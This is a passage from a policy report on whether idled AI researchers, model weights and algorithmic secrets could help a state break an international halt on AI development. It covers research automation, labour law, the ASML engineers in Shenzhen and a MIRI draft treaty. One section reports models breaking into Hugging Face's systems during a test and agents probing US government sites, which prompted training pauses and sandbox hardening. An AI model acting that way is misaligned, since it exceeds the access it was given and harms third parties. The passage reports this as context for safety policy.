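"About half" is probably too high for someone who has only eight chips. The appendix gives the hardware for 23 of the 36 innovations, and ten of the other 13 took more than 10²² operations, which would take over a month on eight H100s. Only about a third of the 36 fall under both limits. The number of operations used in these experiments also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s.

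Barnett also notes that the papers leave out failed experiments and often leave out later tests of whether a method still works in large models. The study could not cover the unpublished methods of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would waste less computing power and might look for ideas that need little of it to test. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, but this result counts against relying on chip controls to achieve one.

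### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that researchers can develop on eight chips may be worth little to someone who has only eight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how a method's gain changes with the amount of computing. A new method that matches an old one's performance with a fifth of the computing has a fivefold gain.

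They first took a small modern language model, reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the design that the transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped.

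They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the curves to the large training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The transformer accounts for 352-fold of this and the Chinchilla result for another 3.7-fold. Together they multiply to about 1,300-fold, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. With very little computing, the same decade of progress gave a gain of perhaps 20-fold.

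These figures are extrapolated from experiments on tiny models, across a millionfold increase in computation from about 10¹⁶ operations to 10²². The study stops in 2023 and leaves out newer methods such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the result, which is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. A group with few chips might have found different methods.

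The history of the transformer fits both studies. Its inventors needed only one machine with eight chips from 2016, but most of its value appeared in training runs thousands of times larger.

### People without chips and chips without people

A group with skilled people but few chips could keep inventing methods during a halt, but it would struggle to tell which methods work at scale and could not make full use of the best ones. A researcher from a leading laboratory could help the group identify those methods by sharing what large experiments had already shown, but the group would still lack the chips to use them fully.

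DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough idea of how much skill can reduce the computing needed to train a model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the training took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for a Llama model that was no better. If DeepSeek's figures are right, which some people doubt, skill cut the chip-hours by about nine tenths, but the run still needed all 2,048 chips for about two months. On eight chips it would have taken 40 years. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

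A group with chips and few skilled people has more to gain from an expert. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released from 2022 to 2025. They predicted each model's score on a broad test from the computing used to train it, its release date and its developer. They attributed a company's consistently higher scores than computing and date would predict to its own techniques. For the best models, computing explained 80% to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others.

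A secret project during a halt would probably train models below the frontier, where technique matters more. But a researcher could not take all of this advantage to a new employer. Part of it comes from high-quality training data and from using a larger model as a teacher, and the employer would have to build or steal both. Models from the same company also differed in efficiency by a factor of about 40, so even good teams do not get consistent results.

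Gundlach and colleagues seem to disagree, finding that small developers gain little from better algorithms. Much of the conflict comes from what "small" means. Their smallest scales are far below that of any useful model, while Mertens and colleagues studied models that people use. The study by Mertens and colleagues is the better guide for a project with hundreds or thousands of hidden chips, and it suggests that a few good recruits could save the project a lot of computing.

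### How long a secret stays valuable

An algorithmic secret loses its value as other developers find methods that are just as good. Most estimates of how fast methods improve compare the computing that successive models needed to reach the same performance. According to one estimate based on 231 language models up to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computing needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions a newer estimate of about sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about tenfold from direct comparisons between models, but it had little data and describes the method as unreliable.

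These rates give a rough lifetime for a secret:

*lifetime in years = log(gain from the secret) ÷ log(yearly gain by everyone else)*

| Yearly gain by everyone else | Secret that halves the computing | Secrets that cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4 months | 1 year |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2 years |
| 1.2-fold | 4 years | 13 years |

The last row is an invented example of slow progress under a halt, included because a successful halt would slow the progress that makes secrets obsolete. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of algorithmic progress follows from growth in computing, a limit on computing would slow progress further. A cooling-off period of a year or two would therefore make many secrets worthless in today's race, but during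 a successful halt it might do as little as it did with Zippe's centrifuge.

The formula assumes that a new public method replaces the secret. If the two can work together, the secret stays useful for longer.

The gap between closed and open developers limits what a departing researcher can add today. Scher puts the open community perhaps several months behind the frontier, so much of what a researcher could sell this year may be public by next year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the open community could catch up more slowly if companies keep more of their innovations secret, although it would still catch up as long as developers share some progress. A halt that also bound the open developers would leave the gap roughly unchanged.

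AI companies act as though their current secrets are valuable. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, study how fast its research was moving. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial reason to be cautious, but the same information would help a government that meant to break a halt.

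### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research, but AI systems do a growing share of it at the leading companies. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The share was over 80% in May and in the low single digits before February 2025. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned in its earlier article that the amount of code overstates the gain in productivity.

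In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a second figure, which covers research as well as code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into several hundred types. Claude studied how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. In August, Claude did none of the work entirely alone, but it led about 26% of research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised.

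It is reasonable to doubt a company that uses its own product to rate that product, but METR's study supports the direction of the change. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the tests.

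In June 2026 Anthropic thought people were still better than AI models at choosing which problems matter, judging which results to trust and seeing when an approach is a dead end. Those are largely the skills an experienced researcher would bring to a new employer. But this advantage is shrinking. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model of November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, these figures do not show that the model has better judgement overall.

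Hands-on experience is losing value too. When the upgrade crashed the training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days of work.

According to Scher, someone who wants to break a halt agreement needs both experts and chips until AI can do the research. After that, "only compute is needed". More exactly, the violator needs unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

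AI researchers would still need to run experiments. In one Anthropic test, Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing, but their solution did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A group with few chips would have the same trouble, and would have to divide its chips between the AI researchers and their experiments. Scher says nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing holds research back. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but Anthropic has far more chips than a secret project could easily hide.

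### Fewer experts, more valuable files

If AI does most of the research, each ordinary researcher matters less to a violator. A state that once had to recruit a whole team might need only the model weights and a few people to set goals and judge results. Those few would be more valuable than before, because each could direct many AI agents.

Researchers may also become less useful without their models. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. After years of working this way, a researcher who joins a project without a comparable model may be slower than a researcher from 2023 would have been. The weapons designers who came to rely on their computer programs during the test pause of 1958 had a similar problem.

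Someone who stole a model's weights would also get its skills. Given enough chips, the model could do the same work for the thief from the first day, and the thief could run many copies at once. Zippe and the British veterans of Los Alamos, by contrast, had to work from memory. The company's code can also be copied, and it records much of what its engineers have learned about training. Tacit knowledge protected the bomb because spies could not copy it, and automating researchers' work removes part of that protection for AI.

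It is uncertain how soon this will matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's data in which AI research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. The extrapolation projects a steep trend from very few data points. Even so, while a violator of a halt agreed now would still need at least some experts, that could easily have changed for a halt agreed in 2028.

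The people who could copy the weights need not be researchers, because a systems administrator or security engineer may have the necessary access without knowing how to train a model.

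## How AI researchers move today and what holds them

AI researchers change employers often and nearly always lawfully. Most who move join another well-known company, sometimes one nearby. A government that wanted to enforce an AI halt would have to start from this labour market and the contracts and laws that already limit where departing researchers may go and what they may take with them.

### Where they go

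The leading companies recruit heavily from one another. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers in technology, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. About 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. People leave over the work as well as pay. In early 2026, several senior OpenAI researchers left or prepared to leave as the company moved computing power and staff time towards ChatGPT, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* (2026).

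Companies also draw researchers, especially young ones, out of universities. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model built on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to join industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. In Russia, the scientists with the most valuable knowledge were mostly older, and older scientists were less willing to work in countries such as Iran. Age does not restrain AI researchers in the same way, because many of the people who know the newest methods are young and used to moving.

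The United States relies on AI talent from abroad. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the LessWrong forum in May 2026, cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the country studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Few of the Chinese researchers have gone back. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced 100 leading researchers from China who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

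China has also trained a large workforce of its own. Researchers at the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the people named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. A Chinese project that broke a halt could therefore hire most of its staff at home. Americans would be useful to it mainly for what they had learned from experiments it could not afford to run.

### Pay and the hiring of whole teams

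Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher, a start-up co-founder, $250 million over four years. That is about three quarters of what all donors put into projects at the two science centres from 1994 to March 2001. The offer is extreme, and most researchers earn a small fraction of it, but it still rules out any scheme to match researchers' present pay.

Large companies also hire a start-up's best people without buying the start-up, in a deal known as a reverse-acquihire. The larger company typically pays to license the start-up's technology, which compensates the investors, and hires the founders and chosen staff. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in such a deal with Character.AI. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, who had left Google three years earlier. These deals are usually quicker than a merger, although competition regulators have examined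 some.

A reverse-acquihire moves a team that already knows how to work together. The North Korean recruiter tried to do the same with missile engineers in 1992. During a halt, a state-backed firm could offer a small laboratory this kind of deal and describe it as a licence for a permitted product.

Researchers value the freedom to publish as well as money. Schneier on Security cites evidence that industrial research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% below those of comparable jobs that forbid it. A laboratory doing permitted work during a halt could offer open publication in place of some of the pay. But when salaries are very large, the laboratory would still have to pay a lot even with a 20% discount.

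### Waiting periods in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars employees who leave a company from joining a competitor for a period. California has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since 1872, with narrow exceptions, so an engineer there can leave one AI company and immediately join another. Since 2024, the state's law has also covered clauses signed in other states.

British courts will enforce a non-compete if it lasts no longer than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Employers also use garden leave, a long notice period during which a person stays away from work on full pay. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some British staff while keeping them from joining competitors for up to a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director then at Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind staff regularly asked him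 how to escape these terms.

A year of garden leave makes many secrets stale in today's race but, like the Soviet cooling-off period, might do little during a successful halt, when secrets would go stale more slowly. Garden leave also only keeps a person from starting a new job, not from sharing secrets in private conversation, and a British court has little power over someone who has moved to Shenzhen.

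The best evidence on the effects of non-competes comes from Michigan, which repealed its ban on them in 1985, apparently without meaning to. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare inventors there with inventors in states that had not changed their law, and found that mobility between employers in Michigan fell by about 8%. A later study by Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan also lost inventors to states that did not enforce non-competes, and that those who left tended to be more productive. A country that imposed long waiting periods before a halt, while others did not, could likewise expect to hold some researchers in place but drive some of its more productive ones abroad.

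### Trade-secret law

California employers who cannot stop a person from leaving can still sue over what the person takes, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. While at Google he had copied more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres. He pasted the contents into a note-taking program on his laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also working with Chinese companies, one of which he had founded. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he were at the office.

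Ding was neither idle nor short of money when he began copying files, and Google took about a year and a half to find out. The case is a warning to anyone thinking of taking files, but it also shows that a careful employee can go unnoticed for that long even at a well-defended company.

Courts can act before a secret spreads if the employer notices in time. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

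Both cases depended on files. Someone who leaves with only a memory of which experiments failed is much harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor has to prove what the person told a new employer. California's courts also reject the argument, accepted by courts in some other states, that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old firm's secrets. The law therefore protects code and documents fairly well but does a poor job of protecting what researchers remember.

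### Rules based on nationality, and travel limits

Under American export law, an engineer in California who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk is exporting it to China, and the employer may need a licence. The rule exempts permanent residents, who include many long-settled foreign researchers, and anything already published. It also applies only to technology on the control lists, which have covered chips and chipmaking far more fully than methods for training models. The US government has begun to use export controls on AI models themselves. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with these controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

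An October 2022 rule goes further and restricts what Americans may do for a foreign employer. American citizens and permanent residents need a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if every machine and document involved is foreign. Within days of the rule, American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese plants, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

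This is the closest existing model for a ban on helping a forbidden AI project. It worked because the people it covered had a lot to lose, including careers in the United States and the right to live there without fear of prosecution. But it does not bind, for example, a Chinese engineer in the Netherlands.

China restricts its own researchers too, though less openly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner held their passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many researchers the limits affect. Under a halt, such limits could keep Chinese experts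 from helping a foreign violator, but they would also make it harder for anyone inside a secret Chinese project to leave and report it.

### The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The nearest recent parallel to hiring idled experts comes from chipmaking. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype could generate EUV light by early 2025 but had not made a working chip by that December.

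The recruiters looked especially for Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, because they had the knowledge and, with no employer to answer to, faced fewer professional constraints. One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and once inside he recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases.

Reuters drew on several kinds of evidence, and they are not equally strong.

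| Claim | What it rests on | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| China offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000 | Government policy documents | Well supported |
| Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, now works on EUV light in Shanghai | Eight patent filings in 18 months | Well supported |
| Huawei's recruiters have approached ASML staff since 2020 | Two current employees, unnamed | Probable |
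| Recruits in Shenzhen use false names | Two unnamed people, one confirming the other | Probable |
| Former ASML engineers built a prototype that generates EUV light | Two unnamed people | Probable, unconfirmed |
| Copying the machine without them was nearly impossible | Unnamed people's judgement | Plausible |

Lin's patents show what he works on now, but they do not tie him to the machine in Shenzhen. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities answered Reuters' questions. A 2026 report carried by Euronext still attributed the prototype to unnamed sources, and Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* describes the extent of China's progress as obscured. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports that two teams are developing EUV light sources in parallel, which is evidence of a serious effort but does not confirm the details of the Shenzhen prototype.

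If the report is right, the restraints on former staff did very little. Everyone at ASML signs a confidentiality agreement, but European privacy law limits how far the company can track people who leave, and the agreements have been hard to enforce across borders. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support. The Dutch government is working on rules to screen staff at institutions that hold sensitive knowledge, but these would not affect people who have already retired.

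The veterans were part of a wider programme that involves thousands of engineers. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components, and a camera films each desk to record what they learn. The team bought parts from older ASML machines second-hand. The project still lacks mirrors and lenses as good as those of the German supplier Zeiss, which holds it back, and people close to it think 2030 is a realistic date for working chips, two years later than the official target. The veterans saved time for a project that already had money and a trained workforce, much as the returning German engineers had done elsewhere.

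The detail about retirees is worrying for AI because a halt would also create a large group of people with fresh knowledge and no employer to answer to. Most of them would be decades from retirement age.

### What researchers say they would do

The most useful survey of where AI researchers would go is from 2019, when Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 people who had published at two leading conferences. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. The researchers cited professional opportunities most often as a reason for moving, ahead of lifestyle, politics and personal ties. A halt would remove many of those opportunities in the countries that joined it, so a country outside it might become more attractive than the ranking suggests.

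Researchers in the same survey put high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries or Chinese technology companies. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but minded other military work, such as logistics, much less. Trust in an organisation is only loosely related to whether a person would accept a job there. The survey also predates ChatGPT and current salaries, and many respondents were academics.

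More recent evidence on stopping work together comes from July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatures within about a day, but it did not ask any company to slow down then. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories also accepted that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone.

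Signing the statement carried little risk, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed and both companies endorsed it within hours. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. If nearly a quarter preferred anonymity when their employers supported the statement, far fewer would probably sign publicly if they would lose their jobs for it.

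The LessWrong proposal of May 2026 calls for just that. A signatory would promise "to walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months, once at least N employees of each frontier laboratory had signed. Neither number is set. The laboratories would include Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the American companies. A website would check that each person worked where they claimed and publish only the running totals until the condition was met, then release the names. Signatories could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

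The condition addresses a real difficulty, because nobody has to stop work until enough others have agreed to do the same. But nobody has launched the pledge. The author wanted to survey laboratory staff first, and had found no way to verify a work e-mail address without some risk that the employer would notice. Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond losing a job. One reader pointed out that some less cautious laboratories were only months behind the leaders, so a long stoppage would need staff from those laboratories too.

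Another weakness of the pledge, as a way to keep skills out of the wrong hands, is that the people who would sign it are the least likely to work for a violator, and the danger comes from those who wouldn't sign.

The proposal does identify one practical problem with any halt. A foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. Unless this rule is changed, an American halt that led to mass redundancies could force some of the best-informed researchers to leave the country within about two months, even if they wanted to stay. In 1992, by contrast, Congress created visas to bring Soviet experts to the United States.

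### What staff did when training stopped

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026, which gives some idea of what AI researchers do when idle. After its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

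The staff were busy rebuilding the isolated environments in which models run code, cutting connections to the internet and extending the monitoring of what models do. Safety and alignment experiments moved to the new systems first. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told TIME that the slowdown had shifted a significant amount of computing and a significant number of researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View.

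OpenAI paused training again in late September after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Before restarting, it cut its frontier training off from the internet and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers and look for ways out (OpenAI, *Securing our frontier model training environment*). Anthropic paused some training for several weeks over the summer. It had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

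Several senior safety staff left OpenAI around this time, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that they had already left when the company announced the August pause, so the pause probably didn't cause them to leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety charity, thought more researchers would have left without the pause. This is one outsider's opinion, but it fits the other signs that some of these researchers care about how their employer handles risk.

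The pauses show that an AI company can move researchers to security and alignment within weeks. The Soviet institutes had no similar ability to move their scientists to new work, and foreign donors took two years to fund their first projects. The AI researchers' new work was urgent and difficult, which is much closer to what Yevgeny Avrorin's bomb designers had asked for than being paid to stay at home.

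The pauses, though, are a weak test of whether idle researchers would help a violator. Everyone kept a salary and expected training to resume, and two weeks is a short time to be idle. Much of the research never stopped, and anyone who was bored could lawfully have joined a rival, so a secret project had no special appeal. Staff with shares also had a strong reason to wait, because both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

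A halt lasting years would change nearly all of this. Security work would eventually shrink or run out, and lawful rivals would be under the same ban. Shares in companies that could no longer build better models would probably fall sharply, so a researcher who stayed in September 2026 to protect a fortune in shares might lose most of it.

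## What proposed AI agreements would do about researchers

No government has negotiated an AI halt, so only proposals show what one might mean for researchers. Four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed one, a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

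The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Someone could still own eight H100s without inspection, and about half of the recent methods that Barnett studied needed no more hardware than that. Better methods would also make these limits less effective over time. The draft relies on an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, and at that pace less than one chip could do the work of 16 after three years. For these reasons, the draft would also restrict research.

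### Banned and controlled research

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or below the computing limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better chip designs

Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, would stay legal if it does not advance general abilities. A division of the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as banned or controlled. Governments would have to prevent banned research. They would monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review.

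The paragraph on assistance matters most for idled experts. It would bar governments from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research, and from supplying it with tools or chips. In an example from the draft's commentary, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part. The post-Soviet programmes attempted nothing this broad. Their grants to individuals did little about foreign students or about institutes that sold their technology, both of which Article VIII covers.

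These duties fall on states, however. Each government would have to prevent banned research by anyone "within its jurisdiction", and would write its own law for individuals. In a post defending the proposal, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says the duties "travel with people and organizations". They would follow a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement only if the researcher's own government made it a crime to help a forbidden project abroad. The American chip rule of October 2022 shows that a government can write such a law, at least for its own citizens and residents.

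### Keeping track of the people

Under Article IX, each country would have a national agency stay in touch with researchers whose work comes close to what is banned and tell them what the limits are. The agency would impose penalties harsh enough to deter violations. It would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries, since someone training a permitted medical model might happen to find a better way to train any model.

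The coalition would also run its own checks. It could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related areas, monitor where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Including former researchers is sensible because the engineers who reportedly went from ASML to Shenzhen had often just retired.

American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and an official from the researcher's home government might sit in to protect the researcher from misconduct. But researchers working on a secret state project are unlikely to describe it in front of an official of that state. The draft partly makes up for this by offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, granting them and their families asylum, and barring confidentiality agreements from preventing reports.

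The interviews would also give each government a lawful way to meet its rival's best researchers. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing, so both would have the same register of people worth recruiting. The paper discusses leaks of secrets in general, but not this use of the register.

Neither binding article obliges a government to offer anyone a job. The commentary mentions incentives as a complement to penalties, and the MIRI team's post promises former developers "funded placements into safer research activities". The team expects a ban to work largely because most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", but a halt would take away that employment.

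### What the ISTC and Overcast are precedents for

Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but it is a poor one because the centre could check researchers' work only on the days it paid for. Their draft also dates the centre to 1994, though its founders signed the agreement to create it in 1992. It describes the centre as a scheme for nuclear researchers, but the centre also paid biologists, chemists and missile engineers.

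The ISTC is a better precedent for the draft's point about incentives, though nobody has shown how many transfers its grants prevented.

The draft's history of Overcast needs more correction. Overcast was Paperclip's first phase, before denial became an official aim. Its recruits lived in military custody, so pay was only part of the control. The draft describes Overcast as another name for Paperclip and as a case of controlling researchers "by simply paying them well".

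More importantly, the United States hired German rocket engineers to keep building rockets, while an AI halt would need researchers to stop their work. A government that gathered its best AI researchers the way Operation Overcast gathered those engineers would have the staff for a secret project, and the other parties to the halt would have good reason to suspect one.

### Hundreds, thousands or millions

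How hard it is to track researchers depends on who counts as one, and the draft gives several estimates. The last column of the table is an illustration that does not come from the draft. It assumes that officials interview each person once a year and that one team does two interviews a day, 220 days a year.

| Group | Size | Basis of the estimate | Interview teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier work | Hundreds | One laboratory head's remark | 1 |
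| Technical staff at leading companies | About 5,000 | Names on model papers, rounded up | 11 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance | 160 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts | 2,300 |
| People with basic AI skills | Millions | For example, 8 million users of a model-sharing site | 18,000 |

The smallest figure is based on a 2025 interview with David Luan, who headed an AI laboratory at Amazon. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". He was judging whom to put in charge, and many more people know something that a violator could use.

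The figure of 5,000 is better supported. It starts from a total of 2,708 contributors named for six models from American and Chinese companies, and adds an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish full lists. Some of those named will have done work that taught them little about training. Others have since changed jobs, and the companies have hired more people.

A government could know everyone on a list of a few hundred people, make each an offer and notice quickly if one disappeared. But such a list would leave out engineers who know why large training runs crash and systems administrators who can copy a model's weights. A list of 5,000 would include more of these people, and employers could supply the names. It would also be manageable, since the State Department was paying about 6,500 senior weapons scientists through the science centres in 2000.

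Seventy thousand is close to the top estimate for senior weapons scientists in the whole Soviet complex, and nobody ever had a proper list of them. Many conference attendees are students or academics who know no company's secrets, so tracking them all would be expensive and lose goodwill for little gain. For the millions with basic skills, a government could rely only on ordinary law and control of chips. The sensible group to start with is the technical staff of the leading companies, people who left recently, and anyone with access to the model weights.

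A recruiter could start from the same place, because more than half of the 5,000 are already named in public documents.

### Ways of checking on people

In June 2026, Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research. Eight are for secret projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitored chips, and three for keeping capable models and unpublished methods from spreading. They are meant for three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known and mostly law-abiding company, and a lone academic or small group.

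Scher ranks whistleblowers first among measures against secret projects. The model for rewarding them is the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would pay no fines, so the coalition would have to fund the rewards itself. The treaty banning chemical weapons provides a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question a plant's staff.

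Lie detectors are near the bottom of the same list. The CIA requires them for its staff, but scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could show where to look more closely. But if five of 5,000 researchers were helping a violator, a test that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would still produce about ten false alarms for every real case, and actual tests are surely less accurate.

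Sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project, are last on the list, but they might do more good than their rank suggests. A buyer with ten posts to fill can still fill them when fewer researchers are willing to join. If any approach might be a trap, however, even willing researchers have a reason to refuse or report it. Stings could also catch people whom no real buyer would ever have contacted.

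At declared organisations, inspectors could oversee monitoring software on work computers, or require staff to work in secure rooms without their phones. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign a statement that no banned research was under way, though Scher concedes this would not stop a highly competent adversary. These measures suit a company that intends to comply, but they don't cover former employees, whom a violator could most easily hire. For idled experts, the useful tools are interviews, employment checks, intelligence work and sting operations.

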